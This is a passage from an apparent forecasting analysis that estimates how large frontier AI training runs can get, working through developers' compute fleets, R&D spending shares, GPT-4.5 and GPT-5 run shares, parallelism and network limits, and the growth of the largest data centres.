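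OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch uses 12 GW as an illustration. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* gives OpenAI's target for 2030 as 30 GW. Growing from 12 to 30 GW in three years means growing only about 1.4× a year. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2031, so 30 GW would be 8% of the total, or about 11% if OpenAI's figure excludes cooling. If OpenAI meets its target, its share in 2030 would be about the same as in 2025.

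Plans for 2030 change quickly, though. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, but a July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of the increase may come from counting more kinds of infrastructure. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November, but they run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, less than double the company's current rate of spending. Companies can also rent more computing at short notice, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, so these obligations are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

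### A pooled national project

A government could raise the share much faster by combining the chips of several companies. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what a US project could do by the end of 2027 if it had most of the country's AI chips and spent as much of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak. By extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies, they got 27 million H100e. With the 8-bit peak rate, 40% utilization and a run of 100 days:

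27 million × 2e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

This matches their headline figure of 2e29. The article also gives 3e29 for the same chips, which would require utilization of about 65%.

Berg and Ho described what was feasible and did not predict that a project would happen. Their total now looks low for a high-end scenario. The Apollo program's peak share of GDP would be about $244 billion a year today, while private spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If OpenAI's fleet kept growing 4× a year, it would reach 28 million H100e by the end of 2027 without any pooling.

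Their estimate of the effect of pooling is more useful. They calculated that combining resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even with no extra spending. Four to five times OpenAI's 11% is 44–55% of the world's capacity, so about half is a reasonable upper case. The 71% that the five large owners held at the end of 2025 is a rough outer limit for the US. The multiplier will shrink as leading developers' shares grow. For a company that already had 25% of the world's capacity, a fourfold increase would take every chip in the world.

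### The error factor

The estimate of the largest developer's fleet at the end of 2025 has an error factor of about 1.3. The estimate of the world total has an error factor of 1.34, so if the two errors are independent, the developer's share has an error factor of about 1.5. For a run in the near future, a forecast based directly on the fleet estimate is therefore better than one that multiplies the share by the world total.

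For a forecast three years ahead, how a developer's share is changing matters more than its value today. A developer whose plans grow no faster than the industry would stay at around 10%. One that grew a third faster than the world for three years would go from 12% to 28%. The calculation from Patel's figures gives OpenAI and Anthropic about 21% each if they split their total equally. A developer could reach 40% if it pulled well ahead of its rivals or bought out their contracts. A median of 20% with an error factor of 2 gives a range of 10–40%, which covers these cases and matches the range Epoch chose in 2024.

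## How much of a developer's fleet goes to one run

OpenAI's training run for GPT-4.5 probably used about 30% of the company's chips for roughly four months in 2024. Over the whole year, it accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's computing. The chain uses the 30% figure because a later step multiplies by the length of the run. Using the 10% figure instead will produce an estimate a third of the run's true size.

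### What developers use their chips for

Part of every fleet runs finished models for customers (inference). The rest goes to research and development (R&D), and final training runs are only one part of that. Researchers also train many smaller models to test which designs and data work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers need these experiments to be sure of their algorithms before committing to a large run, as Transformer reported. R&D also includes generating synthetic training data with existing models and training some models that the company never releases.

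Epoch AI has compared R&D with inference at Anthropic and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A similar breakdown for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's analysis of the company's 2024 spending:

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
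| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents. The other two rows come from press reports of what OpenAI and Anthropic told investors, and Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. Epoch estimated Anthropic's inference costs from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion.

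The share of a developer's computing budget that goes to R&D changes from year to year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing for 2025 at about $9 billion. That is 55% of the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on computing that year, down from 74% in 2024.

Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provides newer figures. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this cost went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

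A third of $8.945 billion is just under $3 billion, so serving customers took at most about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue. The 2025 estimate implies 60 cents. The two figures may not use the same accounting, but a change that large suggests revenue can grow very fast without taking chips away from research. Lorica (2026) noted a similar change in *Anthropic's IPO*, using a measure that includes the cost of training. Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

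### The share that goes to final runs

A split between research and inference doesn't show how much of the research computing goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of R&D computing at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

For OpenAI, the total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for the amortization of research computing over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs would fall to about 7%. Counting only the $1 billion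 for research would raise the share to 12%.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the final runs cost, so Epoch had to estimate that too. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. It used satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and thought that the run probably lasted from May to September 2024:

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
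|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

Multiplying the midpoints gives the cost:

- 63,000 × 122 × 24 ≈ 185 million H100-hours
- 185 million × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

GPT-4.5's estimated cost is about four-fifths of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs, based on Epoch's 9.6% figure. The other models were much smaller. GPT-4o, for example, probably took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the estimate of GPT-4.5's cost is uncertain by a factor of about 2.3.

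MiniMax and Z.ai publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could start from the number of operations in each run and convert it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost estimates are based on the peak 16-bit throughput of the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 15–35% for pretraining and the same prices as for GPT-4.5. At the midpoints, a run of 1e25 FLOP costs about $26 million. The analysis compares each company's spending over four quarters with the models it released in a four-quarter window that starts one quarter later, because developers do most of the work on a model before its release.

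The results have wide intervals. Uncertainty about utilization and price alone can put the estimated cost of a run off by a factor of about 2. Adding up several models doesn't reduce this error, because Denain and Wu assumed the same utilization and price for all of a company's runs, so an error in one is repeated in the others. The estimates for reinforcement learning are even less certain. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

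MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed R&D figure covers computing it bought from other companies but leaves out hardware it owned or leased.

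Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the frontier to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and only OpenAI was training models large enough to matter for a forecast of the largest run.

All three shares leave out large runs that produced no released model. If a company spends four months training a model and then decides not to release it, the cost counts as other R&D, even though the run used the same chips as a successful one would have. The share of computing that goes to all large runs is therefore somewhat higher than these figures.

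### Dollars, operations and chips

Denain and Wu warn against treating a share of spending as a share of FLOP. Experiments lose more chip time than final runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations. Final runs therefore account for more than 10% of the operations OpenAI performed for R&D.

This matters less than it seems to for the supply chain calculation, because run share is a fraction of chips and utilization enters as a separate factor. An idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one, so a run's share of spending is closer to its share of chips than its share of FLOP is. Correcting the spending share for low utilization in experiments, and then multiplying by the final run's MFU, would count the same effect twice.

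Prices are a bigger problem, because developers pay different amounts for the same computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic blamed an operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its computing bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter, as reported by Forlini, to nearly $10 billion in the third, as estimated by You. Its fleet almost certainly grew by a smaller percentage. If a company trains on cheap long-term capacity and rents expensive chips for everything else, a training run's share of the bill will be smaller than its share of the chips.

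### Budget share and fleet share

GPT-4.5 shows how a small part of a year's budget can be a large part of the fleet. Epoch's estimates from electricity put OpenAI's fleet at about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later. If it grew smoothly, it averaged about 210,000 over 2024, and it was also about that size in July, in the middle of the run. The run's share of the fleet was then

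63,000 ÷ 210,000 = 30%

and its share of the year's computing was

185 million H100-hours ÷ (210,000 × 8,760 hours) = 10%

The two are related by

**share of the year's computing = run share × (days in run ÷ 365) × (fleet during run ÷ average fleet that year)**

For GPT-4.5, that is 30% × 122/365 × 1, or 10%. Since a share of the year's computing already includes the length of the run, a forecaster who starts from one has to multiply by the seconds in a year (3.15e7) instead of the seconds in the run (1.05e7). With the H100's 16-bit peak and an illustrative MFU of 40%, both routes give the same answer:

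- fleet share: 210,000 × 30% × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 1.05e7 ≈ 2.6e26 FLOP
- budget share: 210,000 × 10% × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 3.15e7 ≈ 2.6e26 FLOP

Using the 10% with the length of the run gives 0.9e26, which would mean OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 21,000 chips. Using the 30% with a full year gives 7.9e26.

The last term in the formula equals 1 here only because the run took place in the middle of the year. If a fleet grows 4× a year, a run that takes 30% of its chips from January to April uses 6% of the year's computing. A run that takes the same share from September to December uses 15%, because the developer has far more chips by then.

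The 10% calculated here is close to Epoch's 9.6% partly by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. Epoch divides the cost of all of OpenAI's final runs by its R&D spending alone. GPT-4.5's $390 million was only about 6% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on all computing, and dividing 6% by 122/365 gives a run share of 17% instead of 30%.

The two answers differ because of prices. Dividing $6.8 billion by the fleet's 1.84 billion H100e-hours gives about $3.70 an hour, while Epoch assumed about $2.12 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have paid more per unit of computing for its older A100s, or its fleet may have been larger than the electricity figures suggest, which would lower the run's share. The number of chips in the run is also uncertain. Epoch's range of 40,000 to 100,000 corresponds to 19–48% of a fleet of 210,000. So 30% is a reasonable central estimate, but anything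 from a sixth to a half would fit the evidence.

### Is 80% realistic?

In its 2024 forecast for 2030, Epoch assumed that a developer could put 80% of its fleet into one run. That is a fairly good estimate of the share that goes to R&D of all kinds. The shares above range from 55% for OpenAI in 2025 to 95% for Z.ai.

Epoch's 80% is too high because it assigns all of the R&D share to one run. The 80% applied only while the run lasted, which was 4.2 months at the midpoint of Epoch's range, so in a fleet of constant size it comes to 28% of a year's computing. The equivalent for GPT-4.5 is about 10%, so the assumption is high by a factor of a little under 3. Comparing 80% directly with the 9.6% for final runs would put that factor above eight, but this repeats the mistake of comparing a share of the fleet with a share of the budget. Replacing 80% with 30% would cut Epoch's chip-based forecast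 from 9e29 to about 3.4e29 FLOP.

A determined developer could go above 30%, but to reach 80% in 2024, OpenAI would have had to stop all its experiments and cut back on serving customers. In 2025 it would also have had to take more than half of its inference chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Tying up around half the fleet for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's words. Half the fleet is a sensible upper limit for a company with customers and rivals.

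Dean's 40% for training is much closer to GPT-4.5's share, although it covers all of a company's training at once.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. Each earlier numbered version of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before it. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chip fleet was growing more than 4× a year, and its projected R&D spending had nearly doubled.

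The explanation in Epoch AI's article is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. The reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, and Epoch estimates that they allowed a developer to cut pretraining by about 10× for the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match a model with $200 million of pretraining. (The $200 million is a round number, about half of what the cluster estimate gives for GPT-4.5.)

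OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But large models are slow and expensive to run through the practice tasks, and the methods needed a lot of testing and data that OpenAI didn't yet have. Anthropic's models were meanwhile beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model rather than wait.

OpenAI's run share must have fallen sharply as a result. If its fleet grew smoothly through 2025, it had about 600,000 H100e in the spring, and a run with GPT-4.5's 63,000 chips would have used about 10% of them. GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5, so unless its run was much shorter or less efficient, it used under 10% of the fleet, compared with about 30% for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had, but applied the 2024 run share, would have predicted a run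 at least three times too large.

Other developers did the same. Epoch noted that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the largest runs were growing 5× a year. These companies could have used their additional chips for larger runs, but they mostly used the extra capacity for something else.

That extra capacity is also the reason to expect run sizes to catch up, so a year without growth in the largest run is weak evidence that run sizes face a lower limit. Suppose the largest run stays the same size for a year while the fleet grows 4×, so that its share of the fleet falls from 30% to 7.5%. Returning to 30% would make the next run 4× larger without any new chips. If the company takes another year to return to 30% and the fleet quadruples again, the next run would be 16× larger.

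Epoch expected this to happen fairly soon, because post-training would save less computation as it grew. It cites an estimate that the computation used for reasoning post-training grows 10× every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining computation would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then add substantially to the whole run. In September 2025, Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. It also acknowledged that shortages of pretraining data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks, neither of which depends on chips, could hold run sizes down for longer.

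### The error factor

For the largest developer, a run share of 20% with an error factor of about 2.5 is reasonable, which gives a range of 8–50%. The top of the range is the share that You considered irresponsible, and 20% lies between GPT-4.5's 30% and the upper estimate of 10% for GPT-5.

The range doesn't go lower because the world's largest run will be big if even one company commits a large share of its chips to a single run. That company may not have the most chips, since a high share can make up for a smaller fleet. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, slightly more than its estimate for GPT-4.5, although xAI had a much smaller fleet than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

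More disclosure could narrow the range. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measurements that the company wants to make public and plans to have outside evaluators monitor. One of them is how computing is allocated. These figures would help here only if they separated the largest run from other research and gave its start and end dates.

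Forecasters who start from chip supply usually overestimate this share by a factor of two to three, because they assign one run all the chips that a company uses for training or even for R&D. Using budget shares leads to the opposite error. A forecaster who treats the 10% from Epoch's spending data as one run's share of the fleet, and then multiplies by a run length of four months, will get an estimate about three times too low.

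## How many chips can work on one run

A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 350,000 H100e. The largest data centre that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI at that time, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, had about 370,000, and OpenAI shared it with Microsoft. To give a run a much larger share of its fleet, OpenAI would have had to train one model across several sites. That is difficult because the chips in a run have to exchange results constantly, and most chips in a fleet don't have fast connections to one another.

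### Splitting the work

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model's parameters once. A step took about six seconds for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers combine several methods to spread each step over thousands of chips.

With data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their proposed adjustments, called gradients, so that every copy changes in the same way. Each group computes one gradient per parameter and has to receive about two numbers per parameter to complete the exchange. That is a lot of data, but the groups exchange it only once per step.

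Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications across chips. A model consists of layers, which are calculated one after another, and each chip calculates part of a layer's result. The chips have to add their parts together before they can continue. If each layer has two large multiplications, this happens about four times per layer in every step, twice while the model makes predictions and twice while the chips calculate the adjustments. A model with 100 layers needs about 400 of these exchanges per step.

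Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. The exchanges are small, but the later chips have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into pieces that follow one another through the line. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the resulting idle time as

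idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + pieces)

With 16 stages and 16 pieces, the chips are idle 48% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 19%. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time but use more memory. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lets developers put different parts of a layer on different chips.

With all these methods, each chip gets a smaller piece of the work as developers add chips. To be fully used, an H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic needs to multiply grids of about 900 by 900 numbers. With smaller grids, fetching the numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them. For a given model and batch, adding chips beyond a certain point therefore helps little.

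### Links inside a rack, a building and between sites

In a Fairwater data centre, up to 72 chips in a rack share links that carry 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Chips in different racks communicate at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. The links inside the rack are therefore 18 times as fast, or nine times if the 1.8 terabytes includes traffic in both directions.

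Links between sites provide much less bandwidth per chip than links within a site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network with 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites. Even at the smallest site, which has about 110,000 chips, that is only about 55 gigabits per second per chip.

Distance also causes delay. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. Eight chips in the same server can complete an exchange in about 10 microseconds.

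If Microsoft used tensor parallelism between the two sites, the 400 exchanges in a step would add more than two seconds of waiting, not counting the time to send the data. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so the delay hardly matters. Therefore, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a rack or server and use data parallelism over long distances.

### The bandwidth limit

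In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI considered data centres that exchange gradients through a single switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and 8-bit gradients, the exchange takes

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

The 2 is there because the data centres first add up the gradients and then send out the total. If each step takes five seconds, the size of the largest run follows from the number of steps that fit into 300 days:

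- 300 days ÷ 5 seconds ≈ 5.2 million steps
- 5.2 million steps × 60 million tokens per batch ≈ 310 trillion tokens
- 6 × 16 trillion parameters × 310 trillion tokens ≈ 3e28 FLOP

Epoch chose 16 trillion parameters because of a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 320 trillion tokens. A larger model would need more tokens, and each exchange would take longer, so the run would not finish in time.

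A 300-day run of 3e28 FLOP needs about 1.5 million H100e at 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak. One switch at each site could therefore support a run on most of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, as long as the chips keep computing while the sites exchange gradients.

Developers can also install many switches and fibres side by side. Epoch AI expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between data centres by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. The largest possible run grows roughly in proportion to the bandwidth, so this limit depends mostly on how much a developer will spend on its network.

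### The latency limit

Money does less to reduce latency. Training steps have to happen in order, so a run takes at least the minimum time per step multiplied by the number of steps. A larger batch reduces the number of steps, but only up to a point.

The developer uses each batch to estimate how best to adjust the parameters, and more tokens make the estimate more precise. The critical batch size is roughly where the estimate becomes precise enough that additional tokens start to add very little. In the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step at the critical batch size makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch. A step with a batch ten times the critical size makes 91% as much, so the developer processes ten times as many tokens for 1.8 times the progress.

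They assume a batch of 4 million tokens, a model with 100 layers and a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication. For a run of three months, this gives:

- 400 multiplications × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step
- 3 months ÷ 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 2.2 billion steps
- 2.2 billion steps × 4 million tokens ≈ 8.8e15 tokens
- 8.8e15 tokens ÷ 20 ≈ 4.4e14 parameters
- 6 × 4.4e14 × 8.8e15 ≈ 2e31 FLOP

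Adding chips would not raise this ceiling, because the calculation already assumes that every multiplication takes the shortest possible time.

### Why the published ceilings differ

Epoch AI put the latency ceiling at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, a range that includes the 2e31 from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. The agreement is partly luck, because the assumptions are very different. One of Epoch's calculations, which counts only the delays inside a server, gives 6e31:

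| Assumption | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | × 225 |
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months | × 9 |
| Layers | 100 | about 850 | ÷ 71 |
| Minimum delay per layer | 36 microseconds | 120 microseconds | ÷ 11 |

The figure of 850 layers follows from Epoch's other numbers. Each difference has a squared effect on the ceiling, because a run with twice as many tokens also has a model twice as large and so uses four times the compute. Together, the differences raise the ceiling by a factor of only 2.5. When Epoch included delays between servers, the minimum time per layer rose to 400 microseconds and the ceiling fell to 7e30 FLOP.

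Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also give a much lower figure, 2e28 FLOP, for the size at which a three-month run on H100s starts to use its chips inefficiently, mainly because of limited bandwidth. They define inefficient as less than 80% of the utilization a single chip can sustain. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because larger runs are still possible. As long as bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips still do about five times as much work.

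The 2e28 figure is probably too low for current runs. It is based on batches of about 4 million tokens, but Meta used 16 million for most of Llama 3's training and DeepSeek used up to 63 million for its V3 model. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the limit rises with the square of the batch size, so Meta's batch size would raise it to about 3e29. They also assume that only eight chips share the fastest links, compared with 72 in a Fairwater rack.

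Nobody knows how large a batch can usefully be in much larger runs. Epoch AI extrapolated from newer experiments and estimated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with 2,000 trillion tokens of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that if batch sizes could grow as fast as one group of researchers has suggested, the efficient limit would rise from 2e28 to 3e33. Forecasters should therefore treat the network ceilings as uncertain by at least a factor of ten in each direction.

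Both ceilings leave out hardware failures. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days with about 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, a run with a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes, so developers need ways to continue without restarting the whole run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is difficult but likely manageable.

### How large single sites are

The number of chips in one place is a much tighter limit for now. Until early 2025, the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. When Epoch randomly varied its estimates to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year.

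| Date | Largest AI data centre | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Google DeepMind's Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta's Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

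The data covered about 26% of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September. Low coverage affects estimates of the largest site less than estimates of total computing power, because Epoch looked for the largest sites first. But it may have missed a large one outside the United States.

The largest site's capacity grows in jumps, so the trend can be far off for months at a time. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its trend line reaches about 4 million H100e by the end of September 2027, more than three times what Colossus 2 has now. For forecasts a year or two ahead, the list of planned sites is a better guide than the trend.

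A data centre is also not the same as a training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 km, whether or not a network connects them. Several companies may also share a site, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2.

Even so, one site can support a very large run. If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days at 40% of its 8-bit peak:

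1.11 million × 1.98e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 7.6e27 FLOP

The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, so this would be 15 times larger. Smaller sites also have more than enough capacity for a run the size of Grok 4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At roughly 2e25 FLOP each, those runs would together use close to the compute of Grok 4.

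### Training across sites

Developers can use more chips in one run than a single site holds by connecting several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "distributed" training and uses "decentralised" for training with computers from many contributors, but Epoch AI calls both kinds decentralized. Only the first kind matters for the largest run.

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Epoch AI reports that Google used data parallelism between nearby buildings for Gemini 2.5, and that Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

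OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-4.5 at more than one site. If so, the estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s may be too low, because it is based on a single site in Arizona. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said that Microsoft signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious connection between data centres that any company has publicly described. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that a dedicated fibre network lets the two Fairwater sites work on the same training job, with OpenAI among the users. Microsoft spread the work across sites because of the availability of land and power. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said that training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". The announcement didn't name any model trained across both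 sites.

In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below the scale of the largest clusters. It has also said that Google DeepMind had trained models across several campuses. The method therefore works, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it for a run too large for the biggest single site.

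The loss of efficiency could be small. Epoch AI worked through a run of 5e28 FLOP on 3.7 million Blackwell chips, spread over 23 sites with 10 GW of power in total. A 4,800 km loop of fibre connects the sites. The model has 72 trillion parameters, the batch is 1.1 billion tokens, and the run takes 1.8 million steps in 100 days:

- computing time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
- time to send the gradients: 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds
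- delay around the loop: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds ≈ 0.02 seconds

The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, so the run lasts at most 5% longer than it would at one site. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the data centres' construction cost, excluding chips.

The 5% estimate depends heavily on the batch size. With DeepSeek's 63 million tokens per batch, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. The same exchange would then lengthen the run by as much as 80%. The chips can do some of the exchange while they are calculating, and a developer could buy more bandwidth, so the actual delay would be smaller. But the 5% estimate assumes that batches much larger than DeepSeek's are effective for a run this size.

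Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because chips can generate attempts at tasks without exchanging gradients at every layer or step. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning could therefore use distant chips that would help little in pretraining.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single sites, because connecting many sites makes a run more complicated and adds places where it can fail. The choice between one site and many matters more for larger runs. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that the power available to one campus in 2030 would allow runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, while connected sites could reach 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

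### How long it takes to build a site

Large clusters take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A data centre that costs a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and one that costs $10–30 billion takes two to three. The lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing power. Some companies are much faster; Colossus 1, for example, took 122 days to build.

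These delays help forecasters because very large building sites are visible long before they open. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. A building without a roof today is therefore unlikely to host a run that starts within the next few months.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will have 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, more than twice as much as any site has now. Plans for sites can still change, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early completion. A run also can't start before its site opens, and may then take months.

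Longer lead times could slow growth in general. Epoch AI argued that they would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months into 2026, but the expected pause until late 2027 would fit this argument.

### When the ceiling binds

The number of chips in a run is the smaller of the number a developer sets aside for it and the number that can work together. The table compares a fifth of the largest fleet with the largest single site, assuming the fleet had 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 and grows 2.5× to 4× a year.

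| Date | A fifth of the largest fleet | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.4M H100e | 0.5M H100e |
| End of 2026 | 1.0–1.5M | 1.1M |
| September 2027 | 1.9–4.3M | about 1.1M |
| January 2028 | 2.4–6.1M | 3.7M |

Until 2026, a forecaster could mostly ignore the limit on chips at a single site, because the largest site had about as many as a developer was likely to use for one run. In late 2027, a forecast based only on the fleet would be 1.7 to 4 times too high if developers trained at single sites. Connecting sites would close part of the gap. Fairwater Atlanta has about 770,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have 890,000 by February 2027, for a total of about 1.7 million.

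When the number of chips that can work together limits the run, errors in earlier steps of the estimate may not affect the result. Suppose a forecaster expects a developer to set aside 3 million H100e for a run in September 2027, but only 1.5 million can work together, so the estimate is 1.5 million. If the forecaster has overestimated chip production by a factor of 1.5, the developer can set aside only 2 million, and the estimate is still 1.5 million. Underestimating production wouldn't change it either. However, an error in the 1.5 million limit would carry over in full to the estimate.

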